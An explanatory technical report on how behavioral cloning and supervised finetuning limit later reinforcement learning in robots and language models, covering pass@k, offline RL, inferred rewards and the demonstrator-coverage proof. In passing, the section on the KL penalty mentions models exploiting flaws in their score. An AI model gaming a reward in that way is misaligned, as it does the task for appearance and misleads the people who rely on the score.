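# How pretraining by imitation limits later improvement by reinforcement learning

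## What happens when a policy is first trained on demonstrations and then on rewards?

Many AI systems, from chatbots to robot arms, learn in two stages. The first is imitation learning, in which the system copies recorded behavior, such as text people wrote or movements a person made while steering a robot. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, describe this order as standard practice in both robotics and language, and say researchers have worked hard on improving the second stage but paid little attention to whether the first prepares the system well for it.

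*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a well-known early case. The researchers trained GPT-3, a language model already pretrained on general text, on answers written by human labelers. They then applied RL, using scores from another model that predicted which answers labelers would prefer. Newer pipelines have more steps but keep this order. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers trained a separate expert model for each of several domains, such as mathematics and coding, first by imitation and then by RL. They then trained a single model to match all the experts. In robotics, *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations and is then refined by RL or some other further training.

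### States, actions and rewards

Such a system follows a rule called its policy. The policy, usually a neural network, takes in the current situation, or state, and gives a probability to each possible action. The system then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so it can act differently in the same state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. A trajectory produced by running the policy itself is usually called a rollout. The demonstrator is the person or system whose trajectories the policy copies, and a reward is a number that measures how well an action or a whole attempt did.

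Suppose a robot arm has to pick up a can and drop it in a bin. The state is the camera image and the positions of the arm's joints, and an action is the next short movement of the arm and gripper. The demonstrator is a person who steers the arm through the task a few hundred times. The reward is 1 if the can ends up in the bin and 0 otherwise. Wagenmaker and colleagues used this kind of success-or-failure reward in all their robot experiments.

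For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. An action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, which is added to the text. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models on one competition problem, which was to count the pairs of integers (x, y), both between −100 and 100, that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. Their simplest reward was 1 if the model's final answer was 117, the correct count, and 0 otherwise. Since the score arrives only at the end, it is often convenient to treat the whole response as a single action, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

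### Imitation as maximum likelihood

The usual method for the first stage is behavioral cloning (BC). The training data are pairs of a state s and the action a that the demonstrator took there, with no rewards attached. Training adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which means maximizing

Σ log π(a | s)

over all the recorded pairs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the same thing as a loss to minimize, and point out that it amounts to maximum likelihood estimation, the standard statistical method of choosing the model under which the observed data are most probable.

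Suppose the can stood in the same place in ten demonstrations, and the operator reached for it from the left seven times and from the right three times. If p is the policy's probability of going left, training maximizes 7 log p + 3 log(1 − p). The derivative, 7/p − 3/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, so the cloned policy goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, as the operator did. It never reaches from above, because the operator never did. More generally, if a policy stores separate action probabilities for every state, training sets each probability to the fraction of visits to that state in which the demonstrator took that action. A neural network applies what it learned in one state to similar states, so it matches these frequencies only approximately.

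Language models go through the same procedure, usually twice, first in pretraining and then in supervised finetuning (SFT). *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sum of log π(y | x) over all prompts x and responses y in the data. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is the sum of each token's log probability given the text before it, which is the next-token prediction objective of general pretraining. Each token in the training text is in effect an action demonstrated by whoever wrote it. SFT applies the same objective to a smaller set of example responses written by people or other models. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats both steps as mainly imitation, with behavioral cloning as their equivalent in sequential decision making.

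SFT is useful even when RL is the real aim. For example, a model that has never seen the format of a tool call will not produce one by luck. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, describes a search agent that needed a round of SFT before RL "had anything well-formed enough to grade".

### Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts

RL finetuning starts from the cloned policy. The policy produces a batch of rollouts, a grader scores them, and an update to the policy's parameters makes rollouts with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less probable. The updated policy then produces the next batch.

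The basic form of the update goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In the notation of language models, with x for the prompt and y for the sampled response, it is

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

θ stands for the policy's parameters and Δθ for the change to them. The last factor is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises the log probability of y fastest. The reward is r, and the baseline b is roughly the score expected on this prompt. The update makes the response more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. The step size α scales each update. Williams proved that, averaged over the policy's random choices, such updates never point against the direction in which expected reward rises. The formula needs only the value of r, so the grader can be a program, a person,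 a sensor in the bin, or anything else that returns a number.

Current methods differ mostly in their baseline and in how they guard against overly large steps. PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025, *Uncalibrated Reasoning*). GRPO, used for DeepSeek-V4, samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides by the spread of the scores. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25, so before the division each correct answer has a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and that prompt contributes nothing to the update.

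Language-model training often adds a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy. Clay and colleagues note that the reference is typically the SFT model, and that the penalty is meant to keep the language fluent and stop the model from exploiting flaws in the score. The penalty also keeps the final policy closer to the one imitation produced.

The grader may be a trained reward model, as in the GPT-3 work, or a program. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers chose a program, an approach known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because every prompt in their data allowed an unambiguous check, which let them avoid the noise of a learned reward model.

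*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of the policy-gradient update, in which the samples come from a fixed dataset and the factor (r − b) is always 1. Cloning therefore raises the probability of every demonstrated action with equal weight, whereas RL samples actions from the policy and uses the score to determine whether to raise or lower each action's probability, and how strongly.

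### Best-of-N and pass@k

Since RL can reinforce only what turns up in rollouts, it helps to know what a policy can do in many attempts as well as in one. If it succeeds with probability p on a single attempt, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A policy that succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.01 has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in k = 100 independent attempts.

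Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, applied the measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. On a set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples. If its chance of success had been 28.8% on every problem, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them, so its chance must have been far lower on the roughly 30% that remained unsolved. Three example problems in the paper have single-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even a rate of 0.005 gives a pass@100 of about 39%.

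An average success rate can hide variation between starting positions. A robot policy that succeeds half the time from every position has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does one that always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. With ten attempts per position, the first policy reaches 99.9%, while the second stays at 50%. To capture this difference, Sun and colleagues measure pass@k for robots by resetting a simulator to the same starting condition, running the policy k times, and averaging the result over many such conditions.

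Best-of-N sampling draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. With a perfect scorer, its success rate equals pass@N, but real scorers fall short of that. A version of Codex further finetuned on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. Choosing among 100 samples by the model's own average log probability raised this to 44.5%, and choosing with the actual tests raised it to 77.5%. A robot cannot take back a movement, so Wagenmaker and colleagues score actions before the arm performs them. They train a value function, a network that predicts eventual success, on rollouts labeled as successes or failures. In each state, they sample N actions and carry out the one with the highest predicted value.

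### Three meanings of "limit"

A demonstration records an action but not whether it was good or whether another would have worked better. Rewards could show this, but the policy receives them only for actions it tries, and the actions it tries at the start depend on what it copied. Williams noted that search is a necessary part of any reinforcement learning algorithm, and in the methods above, it comes from randomness in the policy's own output. Can RL still find a useful action that imitation left out or made very rare?

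A claim that imitation limits RL may mean that RL cannot find a better action, that finding one is impractical, or that the policy is a poor starting point for learning. Evidence for one of these does not necessarily support the others. The distinction is especially important for language models, where researchers dispute whether RL goes beyond what the base model could already do.

An action is impossible only if its probability is exactly zero. If the robot arm has no chance of reaching from above, it will not do so in a million rollouts, and no reward can reinforce the movement unless the method brings in actions from elsewhere. Wagenmaker and colleagues define a formal condition, demonstrator action coverage, under which every action the demonstrator takes has a probability above zero in the trained policy. Language models seldom face the problem in this strict form because their output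 layer gives every token a probability above zero, but sampling settings can still remove the rarest tokens. In the Codex tests, the model sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the total probability.

Far more often, the probability is positive but tiny. A response that requires twenty particular choices, each with a probability of one half, appears about once in a million samples. For small p, it takes about 1/p attempts to reach the 63% chance of a success computed above, so an action with a probability of one in 10,000 needs around 10,000 rollouts. How severe this limit is depends on the budget. That many rollouts is practical for short answers from a language model, but a real robot that takes a minute per attempt would have to run nonstop for about a week. Clay and colleagues observe that when the reward comes only at the end, a model with a near-zero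 chance of reaching the target may never receive a learning signal.

Even among policies that sometimes succeed, RL improves some less than others. Sun and colleagues compared saved versions of the same robot policy from different points in imitation training. Versions with similar pass@1 reached different success rates after the same amount of RL, and those with higher pass@k at large k did better. Their explanation is that a policy whose successes cluster on starting positions it already handles well learns much the same thing from each success, and has little to learn from on the hard positions.

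## What is lost when demonstrations carry no rewards?

Because demonstrations without rewards leave out how well each action worked, there is a limit to what any learning method can get from them.

Suppose every episode of a task lasts H steps and each step earns a reward r between 0 and 1. Replacing r with 1 − r at every step leaves the demonstrations unchanged, but changes a policy's expected total from J to H − J. A policy that beat the demonstrator by two points under the first reward scores two points below it under the second. Someone who has only the demonstrations cannot tell which reward is the real one. They can try to match the demonstrator, but to do better they have to assume something about how the demonstrator chose. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) treats this limit as part of the definition of the field: the imitator "is not in general intended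 to outperform the expert".

### How close cloning gets to the demonstrator

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, worked out how nearly a learner can match the demonstrator. They considered tasks with S possible states, H steps per episode and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner has T recorded trajectories. In states that appear in the recordings, it copies the demonstrator's action frequencies, and elsewhere it picks an action uniformly at random. Its expected total reward then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a constant times

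H² S log T / T

Almost all of this loss comes from states that are missing from the recordings. At any step, the chance that the demonstrator would be in such a state is at most about S/T. A learner that lands in one may choose badly and, in the worst case, earn nothing for the rest of the episode. It has H chances to make this mistake and can lose up to H points each time, which gives H²S/T. The factor log T appears because the proof also covers demonstrators who choose at random. It disappears if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

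With H = 10, S = 20 and T = 20,000, the ratio H²S/T is 0.1. Multiplying it by the natural logarithm of 20,000, about 9.9, gives a bound of about 1 point out of a possible 10, ignoring the constant. If episodes were twice as long, the bound would be about 4 points out of 20. With the original episode length, ten times as many demonstrations would lower it to about 0.12 points.

Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. For every learning method, there is a task and demonstrator for which the shortfall is at least a constant times H²S/T, capped at H. In their construction, any action other than the demonstrator's leads to a dead end with no further reward. Letting the learner ask the demonstrator for advice during its own attempts does not improve this worst case. Knowing exactly how actions change the state does help, because the learner can then plan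 its way back to familiar situations. If the demonstrator is deterministic, the shortfall then grows no faster than H^(3/2) S/T. Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general improve on BC without reward information if the aim is the best possible policy before finetuning.

Counting states is of little use for language models, because almost every long text is a state that nobody has seen before. Foster and colleagues instead measure the size of the set of policies from which training selects. They show that if one network acts at every step and the demonstrator is deterministic, the shortfall is at most about R log|Π| / T, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and R is the largest possible total reward. With a single success-or-failure reward, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game,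 the shortfall did not grow with episode length. Demonstrators who choose at random can bring back the H² dependence when rewards add up over the episode. The analysis assumes that the set contains the demonstrator's policy but not that this policy is good, so more demonstrations bring the clone closer to the demonstrator even if the demonstrator is unskilled.

### When imitation beats every demonstrator

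Imitation sometimes produces a policy better than anyone it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks to predict the next move in online chess games, using only games by players below a rating cutoff. Models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of around 1500. The transcripts included the results of the games, but training used no reward.

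The improvement depended on the sampling temperature. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities as they are, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely move. The gains appeared at a temperature of 0.001, at which the model nearly always plays its top choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where every demonstrator is equally likely to label each input, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 cannot beat the best demonstrator, because its probabilities, and therefore its expected reward, are the average of the demonstrators'. Low temperature turns that average into something close to a majority vote. If players find the best move half the time and spread their mistakes evenly over ten other moves, each mistake has a probability of only 5%, so the model's top choice is always the best move.

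Low temperature raised the expected chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, as measured with a strong chess engine, and by more than 5 in some positions. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. The model with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass its players. The researchers suspect that its data were too uniform, and they found less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups. They note that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions its demonstrators could not. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this removal of errors skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can surpass its demonstrators, skill selection and skill generalization. They also found that several kinds of diversity in the data help.

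Voting works only if the best action is also the most common one, and demonstrations without rewards don't show whether it is. If most demonstrators make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the policy repeat it every time.

### What reward labels add

Suppose an operator has to get a can into a bin. In 90 of 100 recordings, the operator pushes the can, which never works. In the other 10, the operator grips it from the side, which always works. A policy cloned from these recordings pushes 90% of the time and succeeds in 10% of attempts. Another 10,000 recordings in the same proportions would only make its estimate of 90% more precise, and sampling at low temperature would drive its success rate toward zero because it would push even more often.

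If each demonstration is labeled with its outcome, a learner can compute an average reward of 0 for pushing and 1 for gripping from the side, and switch to the side grip every time without making any new attempts. But if the operator never gripped the can from above, the labels can't be used to estimate how well that would work.

Learning from a fixed set of reward-labeled recordings is called offline RL. Many offline methods train a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) toward

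r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the improved policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

This update lets a learner combine parts of different trajectories. Suppose one recording of a maze runs from the entrance to a junction and then into a dead end. Another starts elsewhere, passes the same junction and reaches the exit, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the move from the junction to the exit gets a value of 1, and the move from the entrance to the junction gets 0.9. The learned policy therefore goes from the entrance to the exit, although no recording shows the whole route. A clone would turn into the dead end half the time.

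The weakness is in actions missing from the data, for which a neural network still estimates a value. If that estimate is too high, the policy will prefer the action and the error will spread to the values of earlier states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list the usual precautions, which keep the policy close to actions for which there is evidence. These include penalizing the policy for departing from the recorded behavior and lowering the estimated values of unfamiliar actions.

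Online data, which the policy collects by acting during training, can correct a wrong estimate for an action if the policy tries that action. Offline-to-online RL therefore starts with offline RL on the recordings and continues with new attempts, often mixing both kinds of data in its updates. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that demonstrations without rewards do not fit into the offline stage, so in their setting all reward information has to come from the online stage. Several methods try to fill in the missing rewards.

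### Labeling with zeros

The simplest substitute for missing rewards is to give every unlabeled step the lowest possible reward. Yu and colleagues tested this with a small labeled dataset and a much larger unlabeled one. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze. With only 10,000 labeled steps from an expert, offline RL scored 17 out of 100. Adding a large unlabeled dataset with all rewards set to zero raised the score to 83, the same as with the true rewards. When a trained model predicted the missing rewards instead, the score was 0.

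Labeling the added recordings with zero reward can help because they still show where each action leads, which lets the Q-function carry value from the labeled rewards back through many more states. But the false zeros also make good actions look worse than they are. Yu and colleagues weigh this bias against the reduction in sampling error from the extra data, and predict that the net benefit is greatest in long tasks with plenty of unlabeled data.

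Their results for a simulated hopping robot show both outcomes, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. With 10,000 labeled steps of mediocre behavior, adding a million steps of random behavior labeled with zero reward lowered the score from 29 to 10. The true rewards would have raised it to 39, so the false labels caused the drop. When the labeled steps were random and the million added steps came from an expert, the score rose from 10 to 96. The researchers attribute gains of this kind to the better average behavior in the combined data. Since the method also keeps the policy close to the data, much of this gain probably comes from imitation.

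Choosing which unlabeled steps to include reduces the bias. On ten simulated pick-and-place tasks, offline RL on the labeled data alone succeeded 61% of the time on average. Adding the unlabeled steps with a reward of zero raised this to 67%. Keeping only the unlabeled steps with relatively high Q-values raised it to 75%, about the same as a similar selection achieved with true rewards.

In all these cases, the information about the goal came from the labeled part of the data. If the whole dataset is unlabeled, setting every reward to zero makes all policies look equally good.

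### Labeling with optimistic estimates

*Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case in which the recordings contain no rewards but the agent can collect some by acting. The method trains a reward model on the agent's own experience and uses it to label the recordings with estimated rewards. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward for any step that is unlike what the agent has tried so far.

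The method measures unfamiliarity with two networks that start with random parameters. One stays fixed, and training adjusts the other to match its output on the steps the agent has taken. The two outputs still differ on unfamiliar steps, and the size of the difference is the bonus. Early in training, most recorded places look rewarding, so the agent tries to reach them. Once it has been to a place and found no reward, the estimated reward there falls and the agent moves on.

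Li and colleagues tested this on maze navigation, simulated hand manipulation and robot manipulation from images. Their method nearly matched a version given the true rewards on the first two but was further behind on the third. Without the bonus, it did poorly in the mazes, where the agent has to search for an unknown goal.

They also removed parts of the recordings from the largest maze. With only a random 1% of the data, the optimistic version still largely matched the version with true rewards. When they removed every movement toward the goal, the version with true rewards failed because no combination of recorded steps led to the goal, but the optimistic version still performed well. When they removed all data from around the goal, the optimistic version never succeeded, since nothing in the recordings drew the agent there. Adding a similar bonus to the agent's own new experience solved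 this. The labels in this method are guesses that guide exploration, and all the reward information comes from what the agent then finds.

### Inferring rewards from the demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from the demonstrations themselves. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, note that this problem is under-specified, especially for situations outside the demonstrations. Their solution is to clone the demonstrator first and then define a reward for which the cloned policy is already optimal:

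r̃(s, a) = α · [log π(a | s) − log p(a | s)]

Here π is the cloned policy, p gives every action the same probability, and α scales the reward. The reward is positive for actions the cloned policy makes more likely than chance and negative for those it makes less likely. The policy's network is designed to give all actions equal probability in unfamiliar states, so the reward there is zero. RL with this reward teaches the policy to return to familiar states after drifting away, which cloning alone does not.

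*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version of the method to π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. The researchers finetuned π0.5 on demonstrations, froze it, and trained a small second policy with the inferred reward. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. On six simulated tasks, the method matched or improved on the original model, and it reached at least 90% success on five. Success on Threading, a precise insertion task, rose from 14% to 92%, but the method made no significant progress on a long assembly task. A comparison method with an ordinary task reward did better on one of the six tasks but lost some of the model's initial skill on most.

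Training π0.5 on ten times as many demonstrations (2,000 per task) beat the inferred reward on only one of the five simulated tasks tested, the long assembly task. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the inferred-reward method performed almost perfectly after about 28 minutes of interaction. The same amount of additional demonstration data brought π0.5 to only about 50%.

These are large improvements for a method whose reward comes from the demonstrations. One explanation is that the cloned models performed well below their demonstrators, and interaction taught them how actions change the state. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that this knowledge reduces the gap. The simulated training also included some outcome information, because each episode ended when the robot succeeded.

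The inferred reward cannot correct the demonstrator's preferences. In the can example, the possible actions are pushing, gripping from the side and gripping from above, and p is 1/3 for each. With α = 1, pushing gets a reward of log(0.9 × 3), or about +1.0, and the side grip gets log(0.1 × 3), or about −1.2. RL on these rewards would favor pushing, which never works. Scherer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give hesitation as an example of a flaw their method would reinforce.

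### Learning values from the policy's own rollouts

Scored rollouts from the pretrained policy do add reward information, because each one shows how an action turned out. Existing data could be used to train a Q-function before finetuning begins, so that the policy has some guidance from the first update. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks. Each run started with the same pretrained policy and a Q-function that was either trained on reward-labeled offline data or randomly initialized.

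Pretraining the Q-function helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning. Where it gave an early lead, the lead disappeared during finetuning. The researchers' explanation is that the pretrained function estimates values for the original policy, while finetuning needs values for the improved policy. They checked this by measuring how often each function rated an action from a fully trained RL policy above one from the pretrained policy. The two functions' ratings differed somewhat even when the pretrained policy already succeeded almost every time. Three ways of optimizing for higher values during offline training did not close the gap.

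Narrow data make the problem worse, because if a policy takes nearly the same action every time it reaches a given state, a Q-function can predict the outcome from the state alone and never learns to compare actions. Dong and colleagues therefore trained several additional policies on the same demonstrations, ran all of them in the environment, and included the scored rollouts in the RL training data. Differences between the policies produced a wider range of actions, and performance after finetuning averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary Q-function pretraining. With the total number of rollouts held fixed, results generally improved with more policies, and five additional policies did best.

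The additional rollouts take time on the robot or in the simulator, but they add outcomes that the demonstrations did not contain. They still cover a limited range, because all of these policies copied the same demonstrator.

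## Why can finetuning fail when the pretrained policy never takes a needed action?

A cloned policy may never take an action that its demonstrator sometimes takes, because the action may not appear in the recordings. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks the missing action makes finetuning fail, no matter how many rollouts the policy produces. Their proof uses one decision and three possible actions, so it is easy to check which assumptions the result depends on.

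### Demonstrator action coverage

The condition at the center of their paper compares the pretrained policy π with the demonstrator's own policy, π_demo. The pretrained policy has demonstrator action coverage with parameter γ > 0 if

π(a | s) ≥ γ · π_demo(a | s)

for every action a in every state s. Since both policies' probabilities add up to 1, γ cannot be larger than 1, and it reaches 1 only for an exact copy of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator sometimes takes an action that the pretrained policy never takes, no positive γ satisfies the condition.

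When γ is small, the policy may need many attempts before it takes an action that the demonstrator takes. Suppose an operator grips the can from above in 10% of attempts. A policy with γ = 0.05 may use this grip in only 0.5% of attempts, so it needs 1/γ = 20 times as many attempts on average to produce it once. Best-of-N sampling then needs correspondingly more candidates to include this grip, and RL needs more rollouts to learn whether it works.

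The factor 1/γ applies to a single decision, and over a long task these factors multiply. With γ = 0.5, the pretrained policy can be about a thousand times less likely than the demonstrator to make a given sequence of ten choices.

The definition does not include rewards, because the demonstrations contain none, so the policy has to keep the demonstrator's bad actions as well as the good ones. The condition is also hard to check on a real task, because nobody knows the demonstrator's exact probabilities. *TMRL* (2026), a paper on finetuning robot policies, instead measures the share of unfamiliar starting positions from which at least one of K rollouts succeeds. The paper presents this as a direct measurement of demonstrator action coverage, but it is pass@k, which measures whether the policy can succeed, not whether it has kept the demonstrator's actions.

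### The three-action proof

Wagenmaker and colleagues' three actions are abstract, but they can stand for three ways of moving the can: pushing it, gripping it from the side and gripping it from above. Pushing never works. In one version of the task, only the side grip works, and in the other, only the grip from above does. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.

The operator pushes with probability 1 − 4ε and uses each grip with probability 2ε, where ε is small. With ε = 0.01, the operator pushes 96% of the time and uses each grip 2% of the time. The operator behaves the same way in both versions, so one can't tell from the recordings which grip works.

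Each recording contains a push with probability 0.96, so T recordings contain only pushes with probability 0.96^T. The probability that none of them contains the one grip that works is higher, at 0.98^T.

| Recordings | Chance that both grips are missing | Chance that the working grip is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

If both grips are missing, the cloned policy always pushes. Any finetuning method that can only reweight the actions this policy already takes will end with a reward of 0, which is below the operator's average of 0.02.

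Suppose instead that the learner may choose any action once its rollouts are over. Every rollout is a push that earns 0 in both versions of the task, so more rollouts add no information, and the learner must settle on the same final policy in both versions. Let p be the probability this policy gives to the side grip and q the probability it gives to the grip from above. Its expected reward is 1 − p below the best possible in the version where the side grip earns the reward, and 1 − q below it in the other. Because p + q is at most 1, the two shortfalls add up to at least 1, and the larger one is at least 1/2. In the worst case, the learner can do no better than choose each grip with probability 1/2.

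Proposition 2 in the paper guarantees a failure probability of at least one half whenever there are fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations. At ε = 0.01, that threshold is only five, which understates the problem. In this example, the chance of missing both grips stays above one half up to 16 recordings.

The recordings may also include the grip that fails but not the one that works. A learner that knew exactly one grip must work could try the recorded grip, see it fail and infer that the other one works. Ordinary RL finetuning doesn't make this inference. Neither of its two actions would earn any reward, and the working grip would stay at probability zero. The right-hand column of the table is therefore the better guide to the risk for these methods.

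### A nearly perfect imitation

The policy that always pushes is a very good imitation by the usual standard, since its expected reward is only 0.02 below the operator's. For comparison, the bound on cloning loss from Rajaraman and colleagues' analysis, with one state and one step, is log T / T, or about 0.23 for ten recordings if one ignores the constant. Yet the policy's expected reward is 1.0 below the best policy's, the largest gap the task allows, and its own rollouts cannot help close that gap.

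Held-out demonstrations could expose the problem, because the clone assigns zero probability to gripping and so has infinite loss on any recording that includes a grip. But with only ten held-out recordings, there is a two-in-three chance that none includes one.

The same failure can occur with an operator who succeeds far more than 2% of the time, if the difficulty is confined to a rare situation. Suppose the can stands in the open in 95% of episodes, and the operator always succeeds in those. In the other 5% it is wedged against a wall, and the operator behaves as in the proof. The operator then succeeds in 95.1% of all episodes. Two hundred recordings include about ten with a wedged can, and ten such recordings contain neither grip with probability 0.66. A clone trained on recordings without either grip succeeds in 95.0% of episodes. The best policy would succeed in all of them, but the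 clone's rollouts contain no information about how to succeed when the can is wedged.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

The probabilities of exactly zero in the proof come from a policy that treats every state separately, like a lookup table. A neural network rarely gives an action exactly zero probability, so it would eventually try the working grip, but this could take many rollouts.

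Networks also generalize across states, so rewarding a side grip on one can may make side grips more likely on other cans, including those the operator always pushed. In a lookup table, rewarding an action in one state doesn't change the policy in other states.

These differences weaken the theorem, but a network can still produce a narrow range of actions in practice. When Dong and colleagues investigated why additional policies helped, they found that actions sampled from a single pretrained policy clustered tightly. The demonstrations were therefore compatible with a wider range of behavior than one trained network showed.

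Clay and colleagues tested this almost directly on language models, using RL that rewarded only the exact words of one movie quote. Unmodified Qwen2-7B produced the quote in 3.52% of samples before RL and 99.9% after. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to avoid the quote until it appeared in none of 10,000 samples, and after the same kind of RL it still appeared in none. Another model, Qwen3-8B, had a rate of zero without being trained to avoid the quote, and RL did not change that. When the researchers finetuned Qwen3-8B on the quote before RL, its rate rose to 42.8%, and RL then raised it to 100%.

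None of these models gave the quote a probability of exactly zero. A quote that never appears in 10,000 samples could still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. Training still had the outcome the proof describes, because it ended before the models produced anything to reward.

### Too little information or too few actions?

In the three-action task, the narrow policy causes two problems. Its rollouts do not show which grip works, and a method that chooses among its actions has no working grip to choose. Wagenmaker and colleagues separated these problems in an experiment on Lift, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a block. They used best-of-N sampling, which needs a policy twice, first to produce the scored rollouts that train the value function and then to propose the actions that the value function ranks.

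When the cloned policy both produced the rollouts and proposed the actions, the success rate after 2,000 rollouts was 68.1%, no better than the clone's 71.0% without finetuning. Success rose to 82.7% when the clone still produced the rollouts but a policy trained to vary its behavior more where demonstrations were scarce proposed the actions. Using the more varied policy for both roles gave about the same result, 81.3%. When the varied policy produced the rollouts and the clone proposed the actions, success fell to 29.4%.

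So on Lift, the clone's rollouts were informative enough, but too few actions were available for selection. This shortage of actions is only one of the proof's two obstacles. The clone already succeeded in most attempts, so its rollouts contained plenty of rewards to learn from, unlike those of a policy that always pushes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the clone never succeeds.

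A more varied starting policy can also help RL methods that are not restricted, as the proof assumes, to the pretrained policy's existing actions. DPPO, a policy-gradient method for robot policies, changes the network's weights and can move toward actions the original policy did not take. On Square, a task in which the robot fits a nut over a peg, DPPO needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success when it started from the more varied policy as when it started from the ordinary clone. Sun and colleagues likewise found that the choice of starting checkpoint could matter when RL updated the entire network that generates the actions.

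### Learning about actions without taking them

The proof also assumes that the learner has no information except the clone's rollouts. In the can task, a single attempt at the side grip would show which grip works, because if it fails, the grip from above must be the right one. Occasional random actions would be enough to reveal this, as would a hint from a person.

A learner may also be able to work out how good an action is without trying it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies language models whose responses have a fixed number of measurable features, with rewards that depend on those features. The learner can therefore use the score of one response to learn about others with similar features. An algorithm that selects informative responses can learn a nearly optimal policy from a moderate number of scores,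 even if the base model almost never produces good responses. This is impossible in the can task because the learner gets no information about either grip from a failed push.

In Foster and colleagues' setting, the learner can obtain responses only by sampling from a model, so poor coverage still increases the number of samples needed. They measure coverage by the largest ratio between the best policy's probability for a response and the base model's. In the worst case, any algorithm must either score at least an eighth of all possible responses or generate a number of samples that grows in proportion to this ratio, up to a limit that depends mainly on the strength of the KL penalty. The proof uses a case where a single good response is hidden among many others. The learner can either keep sampling from the base model until that response appears or search through the possible parameter settings,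 which takes time exponential in the number of features. Clever exploration can therefore reduce how many responses need scoring without reducing how many the model has to generate.

Finally, the can task gives either full reward or none. Partial credit can lead a policy toward a success it seldom reaches by chance. Clay and colleagues compared two rewards on their competition problem, one for the correct final answer alone and one that also gave credit for each of five intermediate steps. The model's success rate rose from 3.92% to 10.2% with the final-answer reward and to 92.2% with the step-by-step reward.

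Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed reward can teach behavior with almost no support in the base model. Their results on this problem support a narrower claim, because the correct answer's starting rate was 3.92%, which is low but far from negligible. A copy trained to avoid the correct answer started and finished at 0.00% under both rewards, although its partial-credit score rose to about 0.6. Partial credit helps when the policy can approach the goal through steps it already sometimes takes.

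### When coverage is unnecessary

Wagenmaker and colleagues describe demonstrator action coverage as a necessary condition "in some cases". Their proof shows that finetuning fails without it in some tasks. In many other tasks, a policy does not need all of the demonstrator's actions.

If an operator sometimes reaches for the can from the left and sometimes from the right, and both work, a policy that always reaches from the left performs just as well, even though it fails the condition for every positive γ. Even the best possible policy usually fails it, because it leaves out the demonstrator's mistakes. Finetuning needs a policy that can take good actions. Covering everything the demonstrator does is one way to ensure this without knowing which actions are good, but it works only if the demonstrator takes good actions at least occasionally.

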